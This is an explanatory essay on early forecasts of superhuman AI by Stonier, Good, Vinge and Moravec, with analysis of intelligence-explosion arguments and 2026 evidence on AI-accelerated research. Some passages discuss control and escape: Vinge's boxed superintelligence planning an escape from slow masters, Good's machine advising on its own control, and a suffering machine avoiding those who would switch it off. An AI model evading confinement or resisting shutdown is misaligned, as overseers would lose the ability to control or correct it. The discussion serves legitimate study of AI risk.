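# Tom Stonier among the early forecasters of superhuman machine intelligence

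## What Stonier predicted, 1984 to 1992

Tom Stonier (1927–1999), a biologist and professor of science and society at the University of Bradford, argued from 1984 on that machines would become more intelligent than people. Others who published this forecast include the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965, the roboticist Hans Moravec in a 1988 book, and the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge in a 1993 essay. All three are better known than Stonier, though his first article on the subject came out before Moravec's book, and he published his own book on it in 1992. He usually used the term "machine intelligence", meaning intelligent behaviour in computers and robots. He placed it on the same scale as the intelligence of animals and people, a biologist's habit that explains much of what is distinctive in his forecast.

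Stonier worked in biology and peace studies before he turned to machine intelligence. According to *Tom Stonier*, his Guardian obituary (Goodman, 1999), his family fled from Hamburg to New York in 1939, when he was 12. He took a doctorate at Yale and taught biology at Manhattan College. His first book, *Nuclear Disaster* (1964), worked out what a 20-megaton bomb would do to Manhattan and made him known as an early advocate of peace studies. He moved to Britain in 1973 to work in the University of Bradford's new peace studies department, and in 1975 he took the university's first chair in science and society. By then he was campaigning to bring computers into schools, and in 1985 he co-founded a company that made programmable robots for classrooms.

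### The 1984 article

In *Thinking about thinking machines*, an article for the American magazine *Creative Computing*, Stonier (1984) compared the computer with four earlier turning points: the Industrial Revolution, the start of farming, the first use of weapons by human ancestors, and the origin of life. He worked backwards in time, making larger claims as he went. The steam engine had extended human muscle, he argued, and computers now did superhuman arithmetic. Farming had changed how people lived, and the computer was about to change the home and the school. Children who grew up programming would be almost a new subspecies, which he named *Homo sapiens cerebrus*, and would come to dominate people who went without the technology.

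Stonier discussed machines that outdo people only under the last heading. He started from the fact that computers in 1984 already performed tasks that once only human minds could do, and far exceeded their makers at mathematics. He granted that many of these machines had a single skill, but he expected that as researchers learned how the mind manipulates information, they would give computers its other faculties, including the ability to deal with the economy, human relations and emotions.

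Stonier's forecast depends mostly on this extension, and he gave it very little support. Superhuman arithmetic shows that machines can reproduce one mental ability. He generalized from the easy cases to all mental abilities, relying partly on the premise that thinking consists of manipulating information. The extension also ties progress in machines to progress in understanding the mind, and Stonier did not consider that engineers might reproduce mental abilities without that understanding.

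Stonier's best observation was that no steam engine had ever designed another steam engine, but computers were already helping to design the next generation of computers. He asked whether, as circuits and programs grew more complex, computers would eventually surpass people and then no longer need them in order to replicate. He left this as a question, and he did not argue that machines designing machines would accelerate progress.

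Stonier expected machines to surpass people "over the next few decades, centuries, or if need be, millenia". This range rules out only "never" and the next few years, and nobody alive in 1984 could have lived to see the forecast fail. Elsewhere in the article he leaned towards the short end, asking whether machine intelligence might matter as much "in the near future" as self-replicating molecules had in the distant past, but he gave no date there either. Goodman quotes Stonier's figure for the growth of computing power, but no year in which machines would overtake people.

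Stonier wrote that denying that machines would replicate themselves was like looking at an aeroplane in 1910 and declaring that it would never reach the moon. The comparison is flawed because no aeroplane ever did; rockets, which work on a different principle, got there instead. It supports the idea that some machine will eventually replicate itself, but offers little evidence about whether the machines of his day were developing toward that.

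Stonier considered the outcome settled and thought the open question was what relationship human and machine intelligence would have. He expected many readers to shrink in horror from the idea that humanity had "begun to evolve beyond humanity", and called their reaction natural. He saw no reason to hurry into the unknown, but thought it would be just as mistaken not to go forward. In support, he quoted Chris Evans, an earlier writer on the computer revolution, who said the moral of the film *Things to Come* was that once people have taken one step towards knowledge, they must take all the others or live "with the insects in the dust". Stonier proposed no safeguards in 1984.

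Stonier next made his case to an academic audience, in a seven-page article titled "Machine Intelligence and the Long-Term Future of the Human Species". It appeared in the journal's spring issue, according to dblp's contents list, *AI & Society, Volume 2, 1988* (1988). The issue opened with an article by Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher best known for arguing that computers could not reproduce human understanding. The listing doesn't include the text of Stonier's article, but the title shifts the emphasis from machines to the future of people, a theme his book also took up.

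### The book of 1992

In the preamble to *Beyond Information*, Stonier (1992) ranked machine intelligence as the most important development on the planet since life itself. He had drawn this comparison in 1984, but now he asserted it. He wrote that machine intelligence was emerging inside human society just as complex, self-replicating molecules had emerged in an energy-rich soup three billion years ago. The processes were irreversible, he argued, and would lead to an "evolutionary discontinuity". Life had been a new way of organising matter and energy, and "pure 'Intelligence'" would be a new way of organising matter, energy and life. He expected people to develop into something that "at present, we would not recognise as 'human'". He closed with a remark by Forsyth and Naylor, two writers of the mid-1980s, that genetic engineering and knowledge engineering were two Pandora's boxes that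 probably held "the seeds of our successors".

The analogy is weak evidence. The origin of life is a single event that biologists know only in outline, so it can't show whether a second such transition is under way or how long one would take. The analogy does show how big a change Stonier had in mind. He predicted that a new kind of thing would come into existence and that the human species would change alongside it, which goes further than predicting a better tool that beats people at one task after another.

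Stonier's publisher presented the book in more practical terms. It said that armies and industries already relied on knowledge-based systems, programs that apply stored expertise to a problem, and that such systems might help prevent accidents like the one at Chernobyl. Engineers needed a proper science of machine intelligence to make these systems reliable, it argued. The book was the second in a planned trilogy, and the first volume had examined the idea that information is physically real, as matter and energy are. This helps explain the odd phrasing of the preamble, which describes life and intelligence as successive ways of organising the stuff of the universe.

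The publisher keeps most of the text behind a paywall, but the table of contents and index are open. The index is detailed enough to match its page numbers to the headings. Together they show what Stonier covered and in what order, but not how well he argued it. Any reading of the later chapters that goes beyond the headings is an inference.

In Chapter 2, Stonier works down the scale of intelligence from people to animals and instinct, then asks whether intelligent behaviour needs a brain, or even a nervous system. The index entries for those pages include the Venus fly trap and the touch-me-not, a plant that moves in response to contact. Proto-intelligence, his name for the simplest behaviour on the way to intelligence, is at the bottom of the scale. In *Machine and Electronic Intelligence*, a chapter of a later book, Stonier (1997) used the household thermostat and the governor that steadies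 a steam engine as examples of mechanical systems that process information, and asked where such systems cross from "mere proto-intelligence" into real intelligence. The 1992 index also lists the governor and proto-intelligence on the same page.

He seems to have defined intelligence by how it helps a system survive and reproduce. The index entries for "survivability" and "reproducibility" both begin on page 15, under the heading "Intelligence: The Basic Definition". They recur together later in the book, including at a section called "Computer Viruses: True Artificial Intelligence", a title that makes sense if surviving and copying oneself are what count. Such a wide definition makes it natural to expect machines to become more intelligent, since it already treats almost everything else as intelligent to some degree. But it also supports a reasonable argument that bacteria are smarter than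 people, and it provides no obvious unit for the comparison between machines and people that the forecast needs.

Stonier also placed groups on the scale. He defined collective intelligence as problem-solving by a group, such as an ant colony or a human society, beyond what its members can do alone. Chapter 4 covers ants, honey bees and dolphins. The fifth chapter, *Information Technology, Collective Intelligence and the Evolution of Human Societies* (Stonier, 1992), covers people and compares two discoveries in physics. Röntgen discovered X-rays alone in the 1890s and announced them under his own name. The 1980s report that gave clear evidence of the W boson, a subatomic particle, had 135 authors from fourteen institutions, and thousands of other people supported the work. Later headings cover writing, printing, an "emerging global nervous system" and then an "emerging global brain", the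 idea that people and computers joined by networks come to act as one thinking system.

This gave Stonier another way to reach superhuman intelligence, without any single machine having to outthink a person. It also makes his forecast less clear, because if a laboratory of 135 physicists counts as an intelligence, superhuman intelligence existed long before the computer, and it's no longer obvious what would be so new about an intelligent machine.

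In chapters 6 and 7, Stonier turned to computers. He criticised logic as a model of thought, under headings that include "The Unlogical Revolution", and compared conventional computers with the brain. He also covered Gerald Edelman's "neural Darwinism", a theory in which the brain develops by selection among groups of its cells, and neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units. According to the publisher's summary, the book's account of the future emphasised neural-network computers. This emphasis is relevant to the weak point of the 1984 argument, because a machine that learns does not need builders who already understand every faculty of the mind. The headings do not show whether Stonier saw it that way.

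### Why computers would overtake people, but not yet

Chapter 8, "The Future of Machine Intelligence", opens with a section called "Why Computers will Become Smarter than People". The index entries for this section include supercomputers, memory chips and the computer as "idiot savant", an old term for someone brilliant at one thing and helpless at most others. They also include Deep Thought, the leading chess computer of the time, robot factories and the steam engine, which suggests that Stonier repeated his 1984 argument in much the same form with newer examples. The section makes the central claim of the forecast but is only about three pages long, less than half the length of the section on whether machines should feel pain.

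The next section, "Why Human Intelligence will Remain Ahead of Machine Intelligence for Some Time", is about two pages long. "For some time" is as vague as the range Stonier gave in 1984. The index entries for the section include educational technology, theories of learning, sleep, dreaming, senility and Alzheimer's disease. Stonier apparently thought that people would stay ahead partly because they could improve too, through better teaching and medicine that protected the ageing brain. That view would fit his campaign for computers in schools and his invention of *Homo sapiens cerebrus*. It would also make the two sections compatible, since people and machines would both improve, with machines eventually gaining on people.

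The last chapter, *Summary and Conclusion* (Stonier, 1992), places all this in a much longer history. It starts from an evolving universe in which stars are born and die, then moves to the evolution of intelligence and to "The Super-Intelligence Imperative". The word "imperative" appears to mean a pressure rather than a duty. The index lists a human, a technology, an immortality and a "cataclysmic" imperative. The last is indexed to the same page as the solar system and the biosphere, so Stonier may have thought that only a higher intelligence could outlast a disaster on that scale. Such pressures would explain why people might try to build a superintelligence, but they don't show that anyone will succeed.

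The book ends with a tribute to Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, the French Jesuit and palaeontologist who held that evolution had wrapped the Earth in a layer of thought, the noosphere, and was heading for a final point of unity. The index entries for the noosphere and a "cosmic function" refer to the closing page. By then Stonier's claims were far from anything a reader could test against events.

### Loving computers and the merger with people

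Chapter 8, which falls between these grand claims, has the book's most practical proposals. Stonier asks whether there could be "loving computers" and, in a section titled "The Need for a Limbic System", argues for giving machines some counterpart of the brain structures that produce emotion and drive. According to the index, these pages also cover the brain's pleasure centres, the pleasure-pain principle, instinct, and Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the fictional rules that forbid a robot to harm people. Stonier most likely wanted to build good conduct into machines' feelings and instincts instead of relying on a code of law like Asimov's.

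Stonier wrote seven pages about pain. He discussed Oscar, a thinking machine that the philosopher John Pollock imagined with some sensors for the outside world and others for its own inner states, and he drew on Moravec in the same section. The index lists "alarm system", "negative reinforcement" and "weighted connections" on page 177, so he probably treated pain as a signal that warns a neural network of damage and changes its connections. It lists "human objectives" and "harmony" on page 179, so perhaps he meant the machine to feel best when it served human ends.

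Stonier deserves some credit for not assuming that a more intelligent machine would be kinder for that reason alone, and for treating its motives as something its builders had to supply. But the biological model weakens his case, because pain in an animal protects that animal. A machine that suffers has a reason to avoid whatever hurts it, which could include the people who train it or switch it off. Its builders would therefore have to tie its feelings to human welfare, and neither a limbic system nor a sense of pain does that by itself. Building a machine that can suffer also raises a moral problem, because people could then wrong it. The chapter's "Plea for Loving Computers", which follows a short section on "lying computers", takes up less than a page.

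His other answer was that people and machines would join. He began with the individual, and the index entries suggest that he started from pocket computers, the Dynabook (Alan Kay's design for a portable computer that children could use) and owners' emotional attachment to their machines. The next section, on "alter ego computers", has entries for death and human immortality, so Stonier seems to have imagined a personal computer that knows its owner's mind well enough to preserve part of it after the owner's death. The global brain then returns as the merger of everyone, and the chapter ends with self-replicating robot factories, the machines from 1984 that no longer need people to reproduce.

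In 1984 Stonier had called the relationship between human and machine intelligence the important question, and merger is an answer to it. If each person's mind extends into a machine, it is less clear that anyone gets left behind. This hopeful picture fits poorly with the robot factories, which have no human part.

### Marcer's objection

A year after Stonier's article in *AI & Society*, the same journal printed the opposite view. dblp's *AI & Society, Volume 3, 1989* (1989) lists a four-page article by Peter Marcer titled "Why Computers are Never Likely to be Smarter than People". It looks like a reply to Stonier, and the opening section of Stonier's chapter 8 looks, from its title, like a reply to Marcer, but there is no proof of either. The index of *Beyond Information* has no entry for Marcer or for quantum computing, and Marcer's follow-ups in the journal don't cite Stonier. *Quantum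 computation* (Marcer, 1989) cites only the physicist David Deutsch and Marcer's own earlier piece, and *Quantum computation and the conscious machine* (Marcer, 1992) adds more physicists and some brain researchers. Marcer did grow more certain. When he cited his first article, he left "likely" out of the title, so that computers "will never be" smarter than people, and the subtitle of the 1992 article included the phrase "the reason why".

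The reason was quantum mechanics. Marcer (1992), in *The Conscious Machine and the Quantum Revolution in Information Technology*, argued that engineers could build wholly new kinds of quantum computing device, that similar mechanisms "may well exist" in brains, and that this gave the basis for a model of "conscious machinery". The argument seems to be that ordinary computers will never match the brain because it is a quantum computer and they are not.

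Even if the brain is such a device, "never" doesn't follow. Marcer thought that people could build quantum machines, and a machine that works as the brain does would count toward Stonier's forecast as much as any other. Stonier's predictions don't depend on the hardware of 1989. In 1984 he was already looking forward to biochips, and his book has sections on superconducting, optical and biological computers.

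Marcer's step from quantum brains to an unbridgeable gap also conflicts with his own main source. Deutsch's 1985 paper on the universal quantum computer stated that the machine cannot compute non-recursive functions, the ones that no step-by-step procedure can compute. It can only perform certain tasks faster, so a quantum brain could do nothing that an ordinary computer could not do with enough time and memory. In 2024, Grabowska and Gunia's *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence* was still calling it a misconception that quantum computers make "hypercomputation" possible, meaning computation beyond the reach of any ordinary machine. Marcer could argue from speed alone, but he would then have to show that brains really use quantum shortcuts when they think, which his "may well exist" does not do.

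Marcer has a point against one of Stonier's premises. Stonier assumed that once researchers learned how the mind manipulates information, they could build the same thing in a computer. If thinking depended on quantum effects inside the brain, the neural networks of chapter 7 would copy the brain at the wrong level. Marcer (2000) was still arguing along these lines in *Hypercomputation*, where he accepted that neural networks were not wrong but found them "of limited application". If he had been right, Stonier's machines would have needed different parts and more time, but Stonier had already allowed millennia for their development.

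## Good and Vinge: machines that design better machines

In 1984 Stonier noticed that computers were already helping to design the next computers, but he left the consequences as a question. I. J. Good had offered an answer in his 1965 paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He argued that machines that caught up with people would soon surpass them, because they could design better machines. Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early ideas, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, dates Good's first description of this mechanism to 1959. It also quotes Alan Turing's earlier prediction, from 1951, that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers".

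### Good's argument

Good began by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", a definition Vinge (1993) quotes in full in *Technological Singularity*. A machine that beat everyone at mathematics but wrote mediocre novels would not meet this definition, nor would one that was only slightly better than the best people at everything.

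Good argued that designing machines is one of these intellectual activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would do it far better than any engineer and could design even better machines. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make.

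Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. By definition, the machine designs better than people do, and since people built it, it could presumably repeat their work faster or more cheaply. But it might not be able to design something better than itself, at least not quickly. It might already be close to the best that anyone could build with the available materials, or the next improvement might be so much harder that even a superb designer would make slow progress.

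Good called the machine the "last invention" on the condition that it be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This is an odd safeguard, because people would get their instructions for controlling the machine from the machine itself, and would have to trust it before they could check it. The argument about redesign gives no reason to expect docility.

Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He also thought people needed one. "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine" is the first quotation in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*. The explosion argument doesn't support this claim, since it concerns what the machine could do, not what would happen to people without it. Building it early also fits badly with his condition that the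 machine be docile, which would seem to require taking some time.

The same collection includes some of Good's views on the engineering. He thought computers were faster and more accurate than people at routine calculation, but less imaginative. He expected computer parts to run perhaps a million times faster than the brain's, but thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably still have to be "ultraparallel", doing a great many things at once. He also thought it would need some physical way of representing meaning.

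### How fast the redesigns have to come

The explosion depends on how quickly each redesign follows the last. Suppose, using illustrative numbers that are not Good's, that the first redesign takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which never exceeds four years however many redesigns there are. In general, if the first redesign takes *T* years and each later one takes *r* times as long as the last, the total converges on *T*/(1 − *r*) when *r* is less than 1 and grows without limit when *r* is 1 or more.

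| Time for each redesign | First five | First ten | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as long as the last | 3.9 years | 4.0 years | 4 years |
| 10% shorter than the last | 8.2 years | 13 years | 20 years |
| Same as the last | 10 years | 20 years | none |
| 50% longer than the last | 26 years | 227 years | none |

Good's famous passage doesn't state the most important premise, which is that each generation of machines shortens the work of producing the next. Without it, machine ability could still grow at a steady exponential rate, but there would be no explosion. If every redesign took two years and doubled the machine's ability, the machine would be about a thousand times more able after twenty years, but people would have time to see what was coming.

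The improvements also have to stay large. If the first redesign made the machine 10% better, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, all the redesigns in the four-year case together would make it only about 21% better. No real process could follow the four-year schedule to the end, because the tenth redesign would have to take a day and a half and the twentieth two minutes. Any process that involves building hardware or waiting for an experiment would fall behind the schedule well before then.

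### Vinge's singularity

Vinge presented his essay in March 1993 at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. He saw four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers might "wake up", large networks might wake up together with their users, people might work so closely with computers that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. The second and third routes resemble Stonier's global brain and his merger of people with machines. Having several routes gave Vinge confidence, since the others would remain open if one failed.

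Vinge also gave dates that a reader could check, writing that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He was this specific because Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising it within thirty years. Stonier's range gives no dates that can be checked in this way.

Vinge based his window on the steady improvement in computer hardware, on which three of the four routes depend. But he expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts, so self-aware machines would arrive only after the hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain. The hardware trend is therefore a better guide to the earliest possible date than to the latest.

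Vinge supplied the premise about speed. He saw no reason why greater-than-human intelligence, once it drove progress, should not produce still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". He argued by analogy with evolution. Animals solve new problems hardly faster than natural selection does. People can solve them thousands of times faster by running through the possibilities in their heads, and machines would be faster again. The analogy makes a large jump in speed plausible, but it doesn't show that each jump would lead to another, as an intelligence explosion requires.

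Vinge called the arrival of superhuman minds a singularity, a word that the mathematician John von Neumann had used for the point at which technical progress would change human life beyond recognition. Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he considered superhuman minds essential to the idea. He argued that forecasts fail beyond that point because the beings driving events would think in ways that people can't. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running at high speed, from "strong superhumanity", which is different in kind. In his example, a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years would still not arrive at a human insight. Strongly superhuman minds might copy and merge parts of themselves, in which case the idea of a separate self, on which most human ethics rests, would no longer apply.

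Vinge doubted that anyone could control such machines. He wrote that Good's machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines and examining their output safely. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked up by masters who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, the prisoner could spend what felt like three years planning an escape while about a minute and a half passed for the masters. Vinge also doubted that building rules into the machine would help, because he thought any rules strict enough to work would make it less able, and competition would favour the more dangerous versions.

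That last argument would also count against Stonier's plan to give machines feelings, if the feelings made them less capable. But the argument holds only if buyers and governments care about nothing except capability. A machine that might turn on its owner is a worse product, and a worse weapon, than a slightly less capable one that won't.

Vinge hoped for more from what he called intelligence amplification, which included better networks, better interfaces, and teams of people and computers. He thought it would probably be much easier than building a mind from scratch, because the human brain already contains evolution's solutions to the hardest problems. His suggestions included chess tournaments for human-computer teams and direct links between nerves and computers. He had also hoped that amplification would be clearly safer, but admitted that he couldn't show it. Amplified individuals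 might form "a rather sinister elite", and people carry an evolutionary history of deadly competition that a newly built creature might lack. His preference therefore rests more on ease and on keeping people involved than on safety.

### The objections of 1998

In 1998, Hanson invited 34 people to comment for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, and 13 did. Good and Moravec were invited but did not contribute, and Stonier, who was still alive, was not invited.

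In his own comment, the economist disputed the premise about speed. He argued that people make the easiest improvements first, so later ones are harder even though the people working on them are more capable. Average IQ scores had risen for a century without accelerating, and computers had made engineers much more capable for decades without making chips improve any faster. In the calculation above, better designers lower *r* and harder problems raise it, and the record up to 1998 suggested that these effects roughly cancelled out.

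Max More, another commentator, expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He pointed out that a very fast mind would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, and would need money and the cooperation of slower people and organisations.

Vinge replied briefly on speed, calling a near-vertical rise "a plausible side effect" of superintelligence and repeating his analogy with past progress. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, fairly complained that admitting a slower transition was possible was not an analysis in favour of a fast one. Vinge conceded more on whether people could understand superhuman minds. He kept his intuition that they couldn't, but said he had no decisive argument for it and had come to find a more level-headed view increasingly plausible.

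He also acknowledged that he might be wrong. He now thought the most likely obstacle was that software would improve only with the logarithm of hardware power, so each doubling of the hardware would bring the same small gain. He would bet on stagnation if people went on engineering large systems step by step, but thought the singularity was probably on its way if they turned to unpredictable, biological methods.

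That symptom has appeared in modern AI, which Pachocki (2026) describes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as mostly harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. He calls this process "less interpretable" than conventional software design. Stonier deserves some credit here because his 1992 book emphasized neural networks, which learn in this way.

In his 1984 article and the preamble, headings and index of *Beyond Information*, however, Stonier does not argue that each generation of machines would arrive sooner than the last. The evolutionary processes he used as models took an extremely long time, so his readers would have no particular reason to expect the change to be sudden.

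### The forecasts in late 2026

Good thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century. The century ended without one, or anything near one. A single miss can't refute a forecast with those odds, but he was clearly too confident. The period in which Vinge expected superhuman intelligence has four years left.

No machine yet meets Good's definition, though the gap is closing quickly in some fields. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, mainly on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics. Models did worse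 at tasks that call for judgment. They fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

AI therefore does not yet meet Good's condition of surpassing every person at all intellectual activities. An intelligence explosion could begin before it does, even while AI is still poor at philosophy, because only skill at designing machines feeds back into the next machine. The failed test designs matter more than weakness at philosophy, because designing such tests is part of AI research.

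The best evidence on the feedback comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the abilities of Anthropic's models have been advancing at about twice the earlier rate (range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI is probably responsible for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

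Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what doubling the pace of AI progress would require. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power, so if only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve two to three times as fast. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra arrived at roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

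In this estimate, a tenfold gain in labour only doubles progress, for the two reasons raised in 1998. Experiments take time, as More argued, and the problems get harder, as Hanson argued. Both slow the feedback but don't stop it. Cotra warned that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

Whether it compounds is still an open question, and there is another explanation for the doubling. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts still running in late 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) noted that progress in OpenAI's models had sped up by a similar factor in 2024, when AI agents were not yet good enough to be the cause. The likely reason then was a new kind of training that taught models to reason at length. Anthropic's models may have got the same benefit a year later. If so, the doubling was a single step up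 to a new steady pace and does not imply an explosion.

Data from OpenAI raise the same difficulty. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 of its models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, so lower is better. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observed that the measure had barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years in which the gains came from later stages of training. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up the first stage for two years and was catching up by applying a backlog of ordinary human research and spare computing power all at once.

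Both sets of figures show a single change of pace. An explosion would need a series of them, with each generation arriving sooner than the last. A few more years of data could settle whether that is happening. Either way, Good's mechanism is no longer hypothetical, since machines now do a substantial part of the work of designing their successors.

The companies building AI treat runaway self-improvement as something to prevent. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote for Anthropic that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". He was responding to Pachocki's proposal that AI companies adopt common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Good had thought human survival depended on building a superhuman machine early. Vinge had predicted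 that such restraint would fail, because advances in automation are so valuable that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

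## Moravec's "Mind Children": computing power and the successors of humanity

Good and Vinge focused mostly on what would happen once machines caught up with people. Hans Moravec, who directed a mobile-robot laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to calculate when they would catch up. In *Mind Children* (1988), he estimated how much computing the human brain does, then projected the falling price of computing power forward to estimate when a machine would match it. Stonier's forecast includes nothing like this method, called hardware extrapolation, but in most other ways Moravec's forecast is the closest to Stonier's.

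### From the retina to a date

Moravec began with the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it better than any other major part of the nervous system and computer-vision programs already did a similar job. Moravec (1989) set out the calculation in *After Life*, his adaptation of the book. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each carries about ten signals a second about spots, lines or movement in its patch of the image. A program needs at least 100 instructions to compute one signal. The retina therefore does the work of 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or a billion, instructions per second, about the speed of a Cray 2, then the fastest commercial supercomputer.

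He then scaled this up to the whole brain, which has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times its volume, because retinal neurons are small. He chose a compromise factor of 10,000 and got 10 trillion instructions per second, which was about a million times the power of a typical desktop computer.

Finally, he plotted how much computing power a dollar had bought since the start of the century and found that the cost of computing had fallen about 1,000-fold every twenty years. At that rate, a supercomputer would match the brain in "a little over twenty years" and a personal computer in forty. In the book, he predicted this would happen before 2010 for a $10 million supercomputer and in 2030 for a $1,000 personal computer.

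The scaling step is the weakest. Roger Penrose (1990), in The New York Review of Books, objected that scientists knew too little about what the parts of the brain do for such extrapolations to be very reliable. The retina is a specialised piece of tissue, and the parts of the brain that plan or remember may work quite differently. But the price of computing falls so fast that, at Moravec's rate, a tenfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by less than seven years. Scaling by neurons alone would give a date of about 2022 for the personal computer, and scaling by volume alone would give about 2036.

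Moravec did change his estimate several times. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, gave this history:

| When he made the estimate | Brain's power, operations per second | When a machine would match it |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | in about ten years, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | in about 20 years, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories |
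| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | about 2020 or 2030, in a $10,000 computer |
| 1990s | 100 trillion | about 2030, in a $1,000 computer |

The last increase came from scaling by volume. It didn't delay the date because the price of computing had also fallen faster than Moravec expected. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), he wrote that the power available at a given price had doubled every year in the 1990s, compared with every 18 months in the 1980s.

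The supercomputer arrived earlier than Moravec had predicted. By his account, Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers in 2004 for about $6 million and measured more than 10 trillion operations per second. That met the target in *Mind Children*, although by his revised estimate the machine had only a tenth of the brain's power. The date he predicted for the personal computer is still about three years away.

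### The 1978 essay and Stonier's growth figure

Moravec had made a rougher calculation ten years before the book, in his 1978 essay *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, published in 1982. He estimated that a typical computer of the time was about a million times less powerful than the human brain. His example was the PDP-10, a machine many AI researchers used, which executed a million instructions per second.

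Moravec reached the figure in two ways. One was to count the brain's neurons and how often they could switch, which made the brain about four million times as powerful as the PDP-10. The other was to compare image-processing programs with the brain's visual cortex, but here he mistakenly converted 10,000 operations per second into 3 million an hour instead of 36 million. Corrected, the second method makes the whole brain about 12 million times as powerful as the PDP-10, or capable of 12 trillion instructions per second, which is close to his estimate in *Mind Children*. A million was therefore a low estimate by either method.

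Goodman quoted Stonier as saying that computer power had grown roughly tenfold every six or seven years for three decades or more, and that computers would be about 1,000 times as powerful early in the next century. The obituary doesn't date the remark, but 1,000-fold growth at that rate takes 18 to 21 years, so he was probably speaking in the 1980s. Moravec gave the same rate in *Mind Children*, 1,000-fold in twenty years.

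Neither man combined Stonier's growth rate with Moravec's gap, but at Stonier's rate of a tenfold increase every six to seven years, a millionfold gap closes in 36 to 42 years. Counting from 1978, when Moravec wrote the essay, it closes between 2014 and 2020. Moravec's website lists the essay under 1981, which would make the range 2017 to 2023. The corrected gap of 12 million, counted from 1978, closes between about 2020 and 2028.

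Any of these would have been far more useful than the open-ended range Stonier gave in 1984. He needed only an estimate of the brain's computing power, and Moravec had published one two years earlier.

Moravec put ordinary computers a million times below the brain in 1978, again in 1989, and again in 2000. The constant gap looks a little suspicious, but he was comparing different things each time. His estimate for the brain had risen a hundredfold, and the "ordinary" computer had gone from a laboratory machine costing about a million dollars to a PC.

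### Hardware without a program

The Virginia Tech cluster had the computing power that *Mind Children* attributed to the brain, but nobody had a program that would make it think like a person. A machine's speed determines how many instructions it can carry out, but someone still has to find the right ones. The machine also needs enough memory to hold them, though Moravec (1998) observed in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* that memory had kept pace with speed throughout the history of computing.

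Moravec accepted that the program was a separate problem, and that people disagreed about how long it would take. His optimism came partly from evolution. In the 1978 essay he pointed out that octopuses, birds and mammals had each developed considerable intelligence separately, which suggested that it didn't depend on a wildly improbable leap. That argument is reasonable, but he also used evolution to set a timetable, which is much less convincing. Evolution took about 300 million years to get from the first neuron to the worm, another 300 million to reach simple vertebrates, and another 300 million to reach people. Engineers had developed electronic switching by 1920, computers by 1950 and "semi-intelligent machines" by 1980, so he expected "truly smart machines by 2010". But there is no biological reason why these stages should correspond, or why engineers should take thirty years over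 each.

His better argument in the same essay was that researchers couldn't run many critical experiments because their computers were too small and slow. On this view, cheap computing power makes the search for the right program possible. The retina calculation then gives a rough date for when researchers could start testing programs on the scale of the brain. They might find the right program much later than that, or sooner if it needed less computing power.

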